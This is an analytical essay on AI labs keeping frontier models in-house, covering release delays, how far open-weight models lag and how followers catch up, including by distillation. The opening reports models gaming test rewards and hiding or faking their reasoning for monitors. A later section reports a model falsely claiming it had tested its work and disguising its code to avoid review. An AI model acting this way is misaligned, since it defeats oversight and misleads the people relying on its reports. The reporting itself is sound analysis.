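The staff mostly worried about control. Labs now train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and stronger models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher thought that models smarter than their developers would succeed in tricking them.

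An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

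Neither company announced a policy of withholding models permanently, and neither denied the debate. Mills's sources were anonymous and she doesn't say how many favoured internal-only deployment, so her article shows that staff are taking the idea seriously but not that executives will adopt it. Anthropic's reply also suggests that if a lab can't control a model, keeping it in-house protects outsiders from misuse by customers but not from the model itself. Unreleased models have already caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

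As a compromise, some people would prefer that labs keep their strongest models in-house and offer outsiders products built on them for particular fields, such as science or business. Fable 5 is already a step in that direction, because Anthropic decides subject by subject which customers get the full model.

### The cases side by side

"Inferred" marks dates that nobody has confirmed. Entries under "Other plausible reason" are guesses based on each lab's circumstances, except where the text above gives evidence for them. The open-weight matches are rough.

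| Model | Finished or first used inside | Public release | Stated reason for delay | Other plausible reason | Open-weight match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | By February 2019 | November 2019 in full | Fake news and spam | Publicity | August 2019 |
| GPT-3 | By May 2020 | API without a waiting list November 2021; weights never | Misuse, income, size | Advantage over competitors | About May 2022, for researchers |
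| LaMDA | By May 2021 | March 2023, in Bard | Safety and accuracy | Google's reputation | Not clear |
| Imagen | By May 2022 | From 2023 | Misuse and bias | Google's reputation | August 2022 |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | Not speeding up the AI race | No product ready | Not clear |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of pretraining) | March 2023 | Safety work | Polish | About July 2024 |
| o1 | November 2023, early version (inferred) | September 2024, as a preview | None while secret | Unfinished; guarding the method | January 2025 |
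| Olympiad model | By July 2025 | Not clear | Polish | Cost of running it | November 2025, mathematics only |
| Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | None planned; stronger Fable 5 on 9 June | Cyberattacks | Cost; research advantage | Not clear |
| Fable 5 | Before 9 June 2026 | 9 June; off from 12 June to 1 July | National security | Keeping it from China | Not clear |
| GPT-5.6 | Mid-May 2026 (inferred) | After 1 July 2026 | Government request | Avoiding an order like Anthropic's | Not clear |
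| Astra | By 1 August 2026 | By the end of September 2026 (inferred) | None known | Unfinished; research advantage | Not clear |
| Research version of Claude | By November 2026 | Unreleased on 24 November | None specific; staff cite safety | Cost; research advantage | None known |

### Did delays shrink and then grow?

Between 2019 and 2022, labs commonly withheld models from the general public for seven months or more, and Google withheld LaMDA for almost two years. By 2025, the wait for a lab's main product had fallen to a few months or less. Buck thinks companies now usually release models soon after they finish training and testing them, mostly because of competition. His median guess is that working at an AI company is as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the staff he asked gave similar answers. That figure covers everything an insider learns, so the release delay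 itself could be shorter.

The delays of 2026 are longer than that, but not long by earlier standards. Fable 5 was released 15 weeks after the first internal use of Mythos Preview, about half of GPT-4's seven-month delay. The government's intervention set Fable 5 back by less than three weeks.

The kind of withholding has changed more. Anthropic announced a model that it had no plans to release generally and sold another with its AI-development skills blocked, and the government took one of its models off the market. None of these has a close precedent among the earlier cases. The models that labs held back in the early years turned out to be fairly harmless, but Mythos Preview had already found thousands of real flaws when its partners got it.

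The table probably understates recent delays, because some of them haven't ended yet. If a lab has had a model since the summer and won't release it until spring, that will eventually count as a long delay, but for now outsiders either don't know about the model or know only when it first did something newsworthy. Older entries are less affected, since most of those models have come out and former staff have talked.

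### What labs did with the models in the meantime

Since 2022, labs have usually used their unreleased language models internally. Anthropic used the first Claude for safety research. OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for programming and to help people judge the output of other models. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely, and their estimates of its effect on their output were far higher than any claimed for the earlier models. They also used Mythos 5 for AI research, for example to investigate a new way of steering a model's behaviour and to strengthen a system for testing agents.

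The earlier models were too weak to give a lab much of a lead this way. Anthropic judges that even Mythos 5 remains well below the company's human engineers at AI research. Among other failures, the model claimed to have tested work from end to end when it hadn't, and tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. So we can learn little from the years of long delays about how much a model that could automate research would help its owner. The clearest sign of an advantage is Sottiaux's remark about Astra, which concerns a wait of perhaps a few months.

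### Did withholding slow the imitators?

Imitators working from OpenAI's paper finished their own version of GPT-2 more than two months before OpenAI released the full model. Stable Diffusion also came out while Google was withholding Imagen, but its developers were already working on similar methods and weren't simply copying Google.

OpenAI held back both o1 and the method used to train it. It had found that it could train a model by trial and error to reason through a problem in steps, and no competitor released anything comparable while OpenAI kept this secret. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew the method. DeepSeek published R1, a comparable open-weight model, only four months after the o1 preview came out.

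Secrecy probably lengthened OpenAI's lead by less than ten months. DeepSeek built R1 on another of its models, V3, which it released only in December 2024. If OpenAI had shown o1 publicly in the spring of 2024, DeepSeek would have known what to aim for but would still have needed a strong enough model to start from.

Followers caught up with GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it, but with o1 only after its release. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had published more about how it made GPT-2. A lab that withholds a model but publishes its method gives followers much of what they need. A published method would help far fewer people today than in 2019, however, because copying GPT-2 cost about $50,000 and training a frontier model in 2026 costs vastly more.

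## How far behind are open-weight models, and what does the measurement miss?

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and their estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months. These broader measurements are a better guide to the usual lag than a single pair of models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and the o1 preview, which came out four months apart. All of the estimates measure from the closed model's public release, so they leave out the time its developer had already been using it.

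### Putting models on one scale

A benchmark is a scored set of tasks. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so no single one works for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a statistical method that places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale, using the values that best fit all the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests.

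Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, maintains an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could finish.

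In May 2026 Epoch AI used the index to estimate the lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. It averaged four months, up from an average of three between January 2023 and October 2025. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

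The four-month figure depends heavily on how Epoch AI defined "significantly". Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out three months after GPT-5. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the 5% rule can credit Kimi with matching Gemini 3 Pro too. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The 5% rule counts uncertain cases as having caught up, so four months is towards the low end of the lags consistent with the data.

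In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind in December. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, which applies a similar statistical method to a different set of tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

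Even for one model on one index, the lag depends on the day you count to. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since then. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's API on 23 October, and counting to that day gives a lag of 52 days. Epoch AI's averages are longer than the lags on release day because they include the waits between open-weight releases.

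### Different tests, different lags

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it level with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis' general index, which makes it 3.4 months behind. The British government's AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found it four months behind on short, specific tasks but almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. One of these attacks is a 32-step break-in to a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

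AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep to a long plan. Still, long tasks are closer to real attacks, and to AI research, so the longer figure may be more relevant.

For open-weight models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in cybersecurity. It warned that the improvement might not last, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just brought some of the largest jumps it had seen. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This fits AISI's warning, but it doesn't prove that the lag grew again, because the two groups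 used different tests. Spatial reasoning also has a longer lag than the general indexes show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

### Training for the test

Developers can read the questions in a public benchmark and train their models on similar ones, which is harder with a private benchmark because its owner keeps the questions secret. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) finds that open-weight models lag by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. The paper's explanation is that open-weight developers train more heavily for public tests, or fail to remove test questions from their training data.

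Z.ai has a financial reason to score well on benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that scores on well-known indexes directly affect the company's share price, though it suggests Z.ai cares only slightly more about benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do. Many labs buy training data aimed at the benchmarks they are behind on. The GLM-5.3 model also can't process images, and a developer that leaves out some capabilities can concentrate on those the popular tests cover.

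Most of the flaws in the private benchmarks make the lag look too long. To keep the questions secret, the benchmarks' owners often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes slightly degrade the models' performance. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in the private benchmark FrontierMath. The true general lag on released models is therefore probably longer than the three or four months from the indexes and somewhat shorter than eight to ten months.

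### Looking backward and forward

All of these estimates measure how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open-weight model, because we can't yet know how long an open-weight model will take to match today's best closed one. When R1 matched the o1 preview in January 2025, it ended a lead that had begun in September 2024. *How far behind are open models?* records the length of that lead, 4.3 months, as the lag in January 2025.

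A backward-looking lag doesn't change when a lab releases a better model. Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the ECI in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in the same newsletter). That eight-point gain was as large as the average gap between open and closed models that spring. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in months stayed the same, because it still matched Fable 5.1. The lag figures will include Fable 5.2's lead only after an open-weight model catches up with it.

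*How far behind are open models?* gets longer lags partly because it measures how long closed models' leads lasted, whereas Raschka's method measures how far back you have to go to find an equally good closed model. The paper divides each benchmark into score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and times how long only closed models had reached each level. A strong new open-weight model can reach several levels at once, including some that closed models reached long before. For example, one data point for Kimi K2.5 shows a ten-month lag, although the model was less than ten months behind.

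### Leads that open and close

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the period since 2022 into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and argue against looking for one continuous trend. Each era began when a frontier lab found a better way to train models and jumped ahead, and the gap then closed as other developers worked out the method. They tested each era's models on benchmarks from that era and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model.

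- Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo became available through OpenAI's API.
- An updated R1 matched the o1 preview in May 2025, after 8.5 months.
- Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, after 4.8 months.

The time to catch up roughly halved from one era to the next, but three points make a weak trend, and the second depends on which version of R1 counts as having caught up. Cloutier and colleagues count only the updated version, whereas Raschka and *How far behind are open models?* count the original. Counting the original halves the second era's time to 4.3 months, which makes the third era's time slightly longer than the second's. Cycles are better supported than the halving. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also shows the lag moving up and down, with values of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for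 DeepSeek V4 Pro.

If leads do come in cycles, a short lag late in one era is weak evidence of how long the lag will be early in the next. A lab that discovered a new training method and kept both the method and the model in-house would begin a new era without anyone outside the lab knowing.

| Estimate | What it tests | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months; 6 under the stricter rule |
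| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long ones |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Work as agents | 4.8 months to match the era's first model |

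### Adding the time before release

Every figure in the table compares open-weight models with closed models that people could already buy. To find how far open-weight models are behind what the labs have in-house, you have to add the time the lab held the matched model before selling it:

**lag behind the internal frontier = measured lag + time the matched closed model was held back**

If an open-weight model matches a lab's model three months after its public release, outsiders measure a lag of three months. But if the lab's staff had used that model for two months before the release, the open-weight model matched it five months after they first had access.

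The formula uses how long the lab held back the older model that the open-weight one has just matched, not how long it has held back its current unreleased model. For example, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 when Ergo's weights came out. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 15 weeks when Fable 5 went on sale. Fable 5 was built on a newer model than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic probably held it back for less than 15 weeks. That would put Ergo between about six and nine months behind what Anthropic's staff were using.

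The sum is too low if another lab had the same capability earlier without disclosing it. It also runs until the open-weight model's public release, slightly after the follower's own staff had the model. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, subtracting the follower's delay makes little difference, and public releases make Chinese developers look closer to the frontier than they are. Interconnects says there is little doubt that the two American labs' in-house models are well ahead of the Chinese ones.

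The measured lag may also have shrunk because labs now hold models back longer before release. Cloutier and colleagues doubt this, because labs held models back in earlier years too. They count a delay of 218 days for GPT-4, and at most 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. Based on those two cases, correcting for the delays would make followers' progress since 2023 look faster. But nobody can yet count the delays for models that are still unreleased, so the comparison is biased towards their argument.

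Even the corrected formula doesn't account for some withholding. Fable 5 passes some requests to older models, so anyone who uses an ordinary account to test its skill at hacking or AI development is partly testing an older model. The results will make open-weight models look closer to Anthropic's than they are.

### If the labs stopped releasing

Suppose the leading labs' models improve by one point a month, and the labs have always sold each model two months after their staff got it. The best open-weight model is three months behind the best one on sale. All the leading labs then stop releasing new models. Open-weight developers have less to learn from, so their models improve by only half a point a month.

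| Months since the last release | Best internal model | Best closed model on sale | Best open-weight model | Measured lag | Lag behind the internal frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 103 | 98 | 96.5 | 4.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 | 106 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 8 months |
| 12 | 112 | 98 | 101 | 0 | 11 months |

The gap in points between open-weight models and the closed models on sale shrinks from the start. The measured lag in months rises at first, because the open-weight model is only slowly approaching the level of the last closed release. By Epoch AI's rule, the lag falls to zero once the open-weight model matches that release. Journalists would then report that open-weight models had caught up, when they were eight months behind the in-house models and falling further behind.

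If withholding didn't slow followers at all, the measured lag would reach zero after only three months, while the lag behind the internal frontier would stay at five months. A measured lag of zero wouldn't show whether this case or the one in the table applied. If only one lab stopped releasing models, the measurement would still cover its rivals' models but miss that lab's own lead.

### Data that would correct the figures

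To correct past estimates, researchers need to know when a lab's staff first used each released model and how the model scored at the time. Anthropic gave that date for Mythos Preview, but labs rarely do. A date published at release also comes too late to show how large the lead is now.

Measuring the current lead would require testing unreleased models. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate may be too low because labs don't always release their most capable models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores, and Epoch's data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI co-mathematician, that has no ECI score. An outside evaluator could run private tests inside a lab and publish only the date and the overall score, after a few months' delay if necessary. The evaluator would also have to record how much computing power the model used,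 because the ECI takes each model's best result across its settings, regardless of how much computing power they require.

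## By what routes do followers catch up, and which would withholding close?

If the leading labs stopped releasing models, followers would slow down only to the extent that they rely on those releases. Followers have at least eight ways to catch up, and several work just as well when the leader's best model stays in-house. A follower that catches up shortens the open-weight lag only if it publishes its weights.

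### Copying a model or working with it

Distillation depends more directly on release than any other route. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which used the answers to train its Qwen models. Anthropic has disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. All the campaigns targeted generally available models, and Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use.

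Keeping a model in-house therefore closes this route for that model, and a limited release may nearly close it. Followers could still copy older models that remained on sale, or a rival lab's models. When safeguards frustrated Z.ai's attempts to copy Fable 5's hacking skills, the company switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model.

Some of these companies also used Claude for their own research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to help build training environments and to study new model designs, Z.ai used it to filter training data, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds that MiniMax wrote and refined internal software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

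Followers can replace a withheld assistant with another, though. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code in July 2026 because the tool had been checking whether users were in China (Hale, 2026, *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*). Chinese technology companies were by then moving to domestic coding tools, including ByteDance's Trae and Alibaba's Qoder (Chang, 2026, *Beyond Claude Code*). So a follower that can't use a withheld model loses only the difference between that model and the best assistant it can get elsewhere. Withholding narrows this route, and does so more as the withheld model pulls further ahead of the alternatives.

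### Two years from GPT-3 to an open equal

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, examined how models like GPT-3 had spread. He compared nine models, spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted roughly 30 people, 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. Many of his numbers are rough guesses with wide ranges, and he left out leaks and espionage because they didn't seem to have mattered so far.

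DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3, but didn't announce it for another year. The first equally good model that outside researchers could download, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3. A well-funded company can evidently match a leader long before anyone publishes comparable weights.

Cottier judges that a lack of computing power held followers back most, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. He estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that OPT-175B's cost only $1.7 million two years later, partly because chips had become more efficient. EleutherAI, a group made up mostly of part-time contributors, also set out to replicate GPT-3. CoreWeave, a cloud company, gave the group free computing power, but EleutherAI only reached 20 billion parameters, against GPT-3's 175 billion. Even so,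 Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that, to their knowledge, it was the largest model of its type with public weights.

Withholding a lab's best model does not make chips scarcer for followers. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, which would pay for a lot of computing power if the company can get the chips. Withholding might also help followers pay for chips, since some customers who can't buy the best model will buy a follower's model instead.

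Published papers helped followers too. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training settings, and EleutherAI reused the settings instead of searching for its own, which Cottier thinks saved it about a month. OpenAI did not publish its training code. Cottier estimates that open code would have brought EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B forward by about two months (90% range of one to six months) and Meta's OPT-175B by about two weeks (one to six weeks). Meta needed the help less because it had more engineers, and they were more experienced.

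The difference matters because the open-weight lag depends on the first developer to catch up. In 2022 that was Meta, so keeping the code secret added perhaps two weeks to a lag of 23 months, and the two months EleutherAI lost did not affect it. The leading open-weight developers of 2026, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, resemble Meta much more than a volunteer group, so secrecy may hardly delay them even where it would badly delay a university lab. But two weeks was almost a fifth of Meta's 11-week project, so a strong follower could lose more time on a longer project.

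These estimates are about withholding code, which is a separate decision from withholding a model. GPT-3 was available through an API for almost the whole 23 months. A lab could keep a model in-house and still publish a paper explaining how it works, and the paper would help followers as much as it would if the model were on sale.

According to Rethink Priorities, publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped followers most. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build something similar, but they hadn't realised how useful such a large model would be. Interest in GPT-3 took off when people began posting its outputs from the API, rather than when the paper came out. Keeping the model in-house would have prevented much of that publicity.

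Followers can catch up by making the same discoveries independently. No release policy can prevent this, but secrecy can make followers wait until it happens. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on the benefits of scale, another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months. DeepMind had started scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared.

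### How much the o1 preview gave away

OpenAI told outsiders much less about o1 than it had about GPT-3. When it released the preview in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success over many attempts. Customers could see that a model that reasoned at length before answering did far better at mathematics and programming. But OpenAI didn't publish the details of how it trained the model, and showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning.

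Followers trying to reproduce o1 knew roughly what to aim for but had to guess at the method, and some guessed at one more complicated than they needed. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin et al., October 2024) built branching trees of possible reasoning steps, then used GPT-4 to refine them into training examples. *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a December 2024 survey, also treated search through possible answers as a central part of reproducing o1.

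By November the academics behind the first of these attempts had tried distillation. In Part 2 of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an existing model on tens of thousands of reasoning examples taken from o1. The resulting model beat the o1 preview on the AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, ten weeks after the preview came out. *Scaling of Search and Learning* points out that they had copied o1-mini, a smaller model that also beats the preview on this contest, so the new model hadn't necessarily outperformed the model it copied.

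DeepSeek used a simpler method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the company's V3 base model on problems with answers that a computer could check. The researchers rewarded the model for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in a fixed format, and gave it no examples of reasoning to imitate. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to the 74.4% of OpenAI's September model. The full R1, which they first trained on a few thousand worked examples, scored 79.8%, slightly above a December version of o1. The paper credits o1 with being the first to improve results by reasoning for longer, and says that how to do this well had remained an open question.

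DeepSeek may have had more than the demonstration to go on, but this is disputed. People at OpenAI reportedly suspected that it had trained R1 on their models' outputs. When DeepSeek submitted a later version of the paper to *Nature*, it denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples but acknowledged that its base model's training data included AI-written text from the web. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper, says he can't be completely sure that DeepSeek didn't use OpenAI's examples, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggest the recipe works without them.

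NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled American models to train R1 and V3. But their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out months after R1, so the list can't be a reliable guide to what went into the original R1. R1 shows that a strong lab with a good base model could work out a usable method within about four months of seeing the result, but because DeepSeek may also have distilled American models, R1 is not a clean test of whether seeing the result was enough on its own.

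DeepSeek then published R1's recipe and weights. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. A frontier lab that wants to protect a method has to keep it from every capable follower, because the first one to find it may publish it.

A model that never leaves the lab gives away less than o1 did, since outsiders can't try it or study its answers. But labs like to announce their results, as OpenAI did with its olympiad model before the public could use it. Followers can learn from such an announcement what is possible and sometimes get hints about how to do it. Internal-only deployment therefore narrows this route, but closes it only if the lab and its staff also keep quiet.

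### Departing staff and stolen models

Several people who had worked on GPT-3, including Amodei, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company had its first model by the next spring. People who change employers can't legally take files, but they do take an understanding of what worked and which expensive experiments failed.

Withholding leaves this route open and may make it more valuable. Buck's guess that insiders see about 2.5 months ahead reflects how soon labs now release their models. If labs stopped releasing them, each departing employee would know more that rivals didn't, and rivals would have reason to pay more to hire them. A lab can respond by telling fewer of its own staff how its models work, but this would hurt its research somewhat.

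Followers can also catch up by using stolen files or leaked weights. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working for Chinese companies. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

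Withholding could make theft more attractive. A company that can use a model through an API, even with fake accounts, can get much of the benefit without stealing the weights. If the lab offers no access, the company can get the model only by stealing it, as China does in *AI 2027*. AI Frontiers calls unreleased models "the crown jewels that adversaries desperately want to steal" and warns that a security failure could carry over into later generations, because labs use these models to build their successors.

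The motive to steal a model's weights is already strong when the model is on sale, because the weights are worth much more than access to it. A thief can run them without limits, remove the safeguards and train them further. An in-house model can also be easier to guard. A lab that sells a model has to run it on servers that accept customers' requests, often including servers at cloud companies. It can keep an in-house model in fewer places with fewer outside connections, if it accepts the inconvenience.

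A rough calculation shows how much extra risk of theft would outweigh the benefit of withholding a model. Suppose a follower depends entirely on released models, and withholding would double the lab's lead over it from 9 to 18 months. Suppose also that a theft would wipe out the lead, and that nobody would steal the model if it were on sale. Withholding would then shorten the average lead only if it made theft more than 50% likely. Withholding adds little to the lead over a follower that relies on its own research, so even a small extra risk of theft could make it counterproductive.

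The theft argument is therefore weak for followers that rely on distillation and much stronger for well-funded rivals with help from a capable intelligence service. It also applies less to open-weight models than to closed rivals. A thief that published stolen weights would probably reveal the theft, because the lab could recognise its own model. The thief might instead use the stolen model privately, perhaps to train another model and publish that.

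### What withholding does to each route

The table assumes that all the leading labs withhold their new models. If only one did, followers could keep copying and using its rivals' models.

| Route | Real case | Effect of internal-only deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Copying outputs | Alibaba's use of Claude to train Qwen | Closes it for new models; older ones on sale remain exposed |
| Using the model as an assistant | SenseTime's use of Claude to run training | Narrows it; followers fall back on weaker assistants |
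| Learning what is possible | DeepSeek's R1 after the o1 preview | Narrows it; closes it only if the lab also stays silent |
| Published papers | EleutherAI's reuse of GPT-3's settings | Leaves it open unless the lab stops publishing |
| Staff who change employer | OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic | Leaves it open; each departure may matter more |
| Stolen weights or secrets | The charges against Linwei Ding | Leaves it open; stronger motive, possibly better security |
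| Independent discovery | DeepMind's early work on large language models | Leaves it open |
| More computing power | Meta's cheaper training of OPT-175B | Leaves it open; followers may gain customers |

Withholding closes only one of the eight routes, distillation, but it may be the one that Chinese developers use most. The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe distillation as the core of six Chinese developers' strategies. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns, which is good evidence that the companies want the outputs but weaker evidence of how much they gain from them. The GPT-3 study found that computing power mattered most, but it covers a period when followers had few strong models to copy. If the agencies are right, withholding could slow followers considerably even with the other routes open.

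## How much does distillation help followers, and can labs block it?

Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to stop competitors from training on their models' outputs. If they can do that while still selling access to the models, keeping a model in-house adds little protection against copying. Otherwise, it could add a lot, provided that followers depend on copying.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

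In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to respond as the teacher did. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step t, it gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability. Call the teacher's probabilities pₜ(v) and the student's qₜ(v). A developer that can see all the teacher's probabilities trains the student to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

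**L(full) = Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) )**

The loss is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at every step. A lab that distills its own model can use this method. A customer of a closed model normally receives only text, and can only train the student to give a high probability to each token yₜ that the teacher wrote:

**L(text) = −Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ)**

If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.6 to the loss, compared with 0.5 at 60%. Averaged over many samples of the teacher's writing, the two losses differ by an amount the student can't change, so training on either moves the student towards the same behaviour.

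Learning from text alone is slower, though. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Someone who can see the full probabilities learns them at once. Someone who sees only text gets one word per answer, and after 100 answers their estimate of the 60% would still typically be off by about five percentage points. This is one reason copying a closed model takes so many requests, which helps labs notice the copying.

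A student model learns more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its answers alone. If the teacher solves a hard mathematics problem and shows only the final number, the student has a few tokens to imitate and must find the method itself. With 5,000 tokens of working, it can imitate each small step, and many of the same steps will help with other problems. The working also shows how the teacher checks its results and when it abandons an approach. OpenAI, Anthropic and others therefore hide some or all of their models' reasoning.

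A follower can use a stronger model for more than generating examples to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists four uses. A developer can collect the stronger model's reasoning. It can also have the model write new training material, remove errors and duplicates from existing data, or grade the output of the model being trained. Grading becomes more valuable as tasks get harder. Any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether a program still works correctly after being rewritten in another language.

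### What the student doesn't get

Distilling a model doesn't give a follower the original lab's training code, its chips or the staff who keep a large training run going. The follower still needs a good base model of its own, because a weak one can't reproduce everything in the examples it is trained on.

Skills that a model learned by trial and error are also hard to pass on through examples alone. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. The teacher's examples show what to do after good moves, but the student will make mistakes the teacher never made and have no example of how to recover. The student needs to attempt tasks itself, through reinforcement learning, and the follower has to pay for the chips that run those attempts.

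Imitation does make that practice more productive. A model earns no reward on a problem it never solves, so it learns nothing from that problem. As CNAS explains, a model that has first imitated good solutions can solve more of the practice problems, so it can learn from harder ones.

When DeepSeek developed R1, it compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model scored 47% on the AIME mathematics contest when trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when trained instead to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning. For a small model, copying a strong teacher was cheaper and worked far better. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning. It also thought that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

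### How much did the accused companies take?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers for reinforcement learning |
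| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents and the use of software tools |

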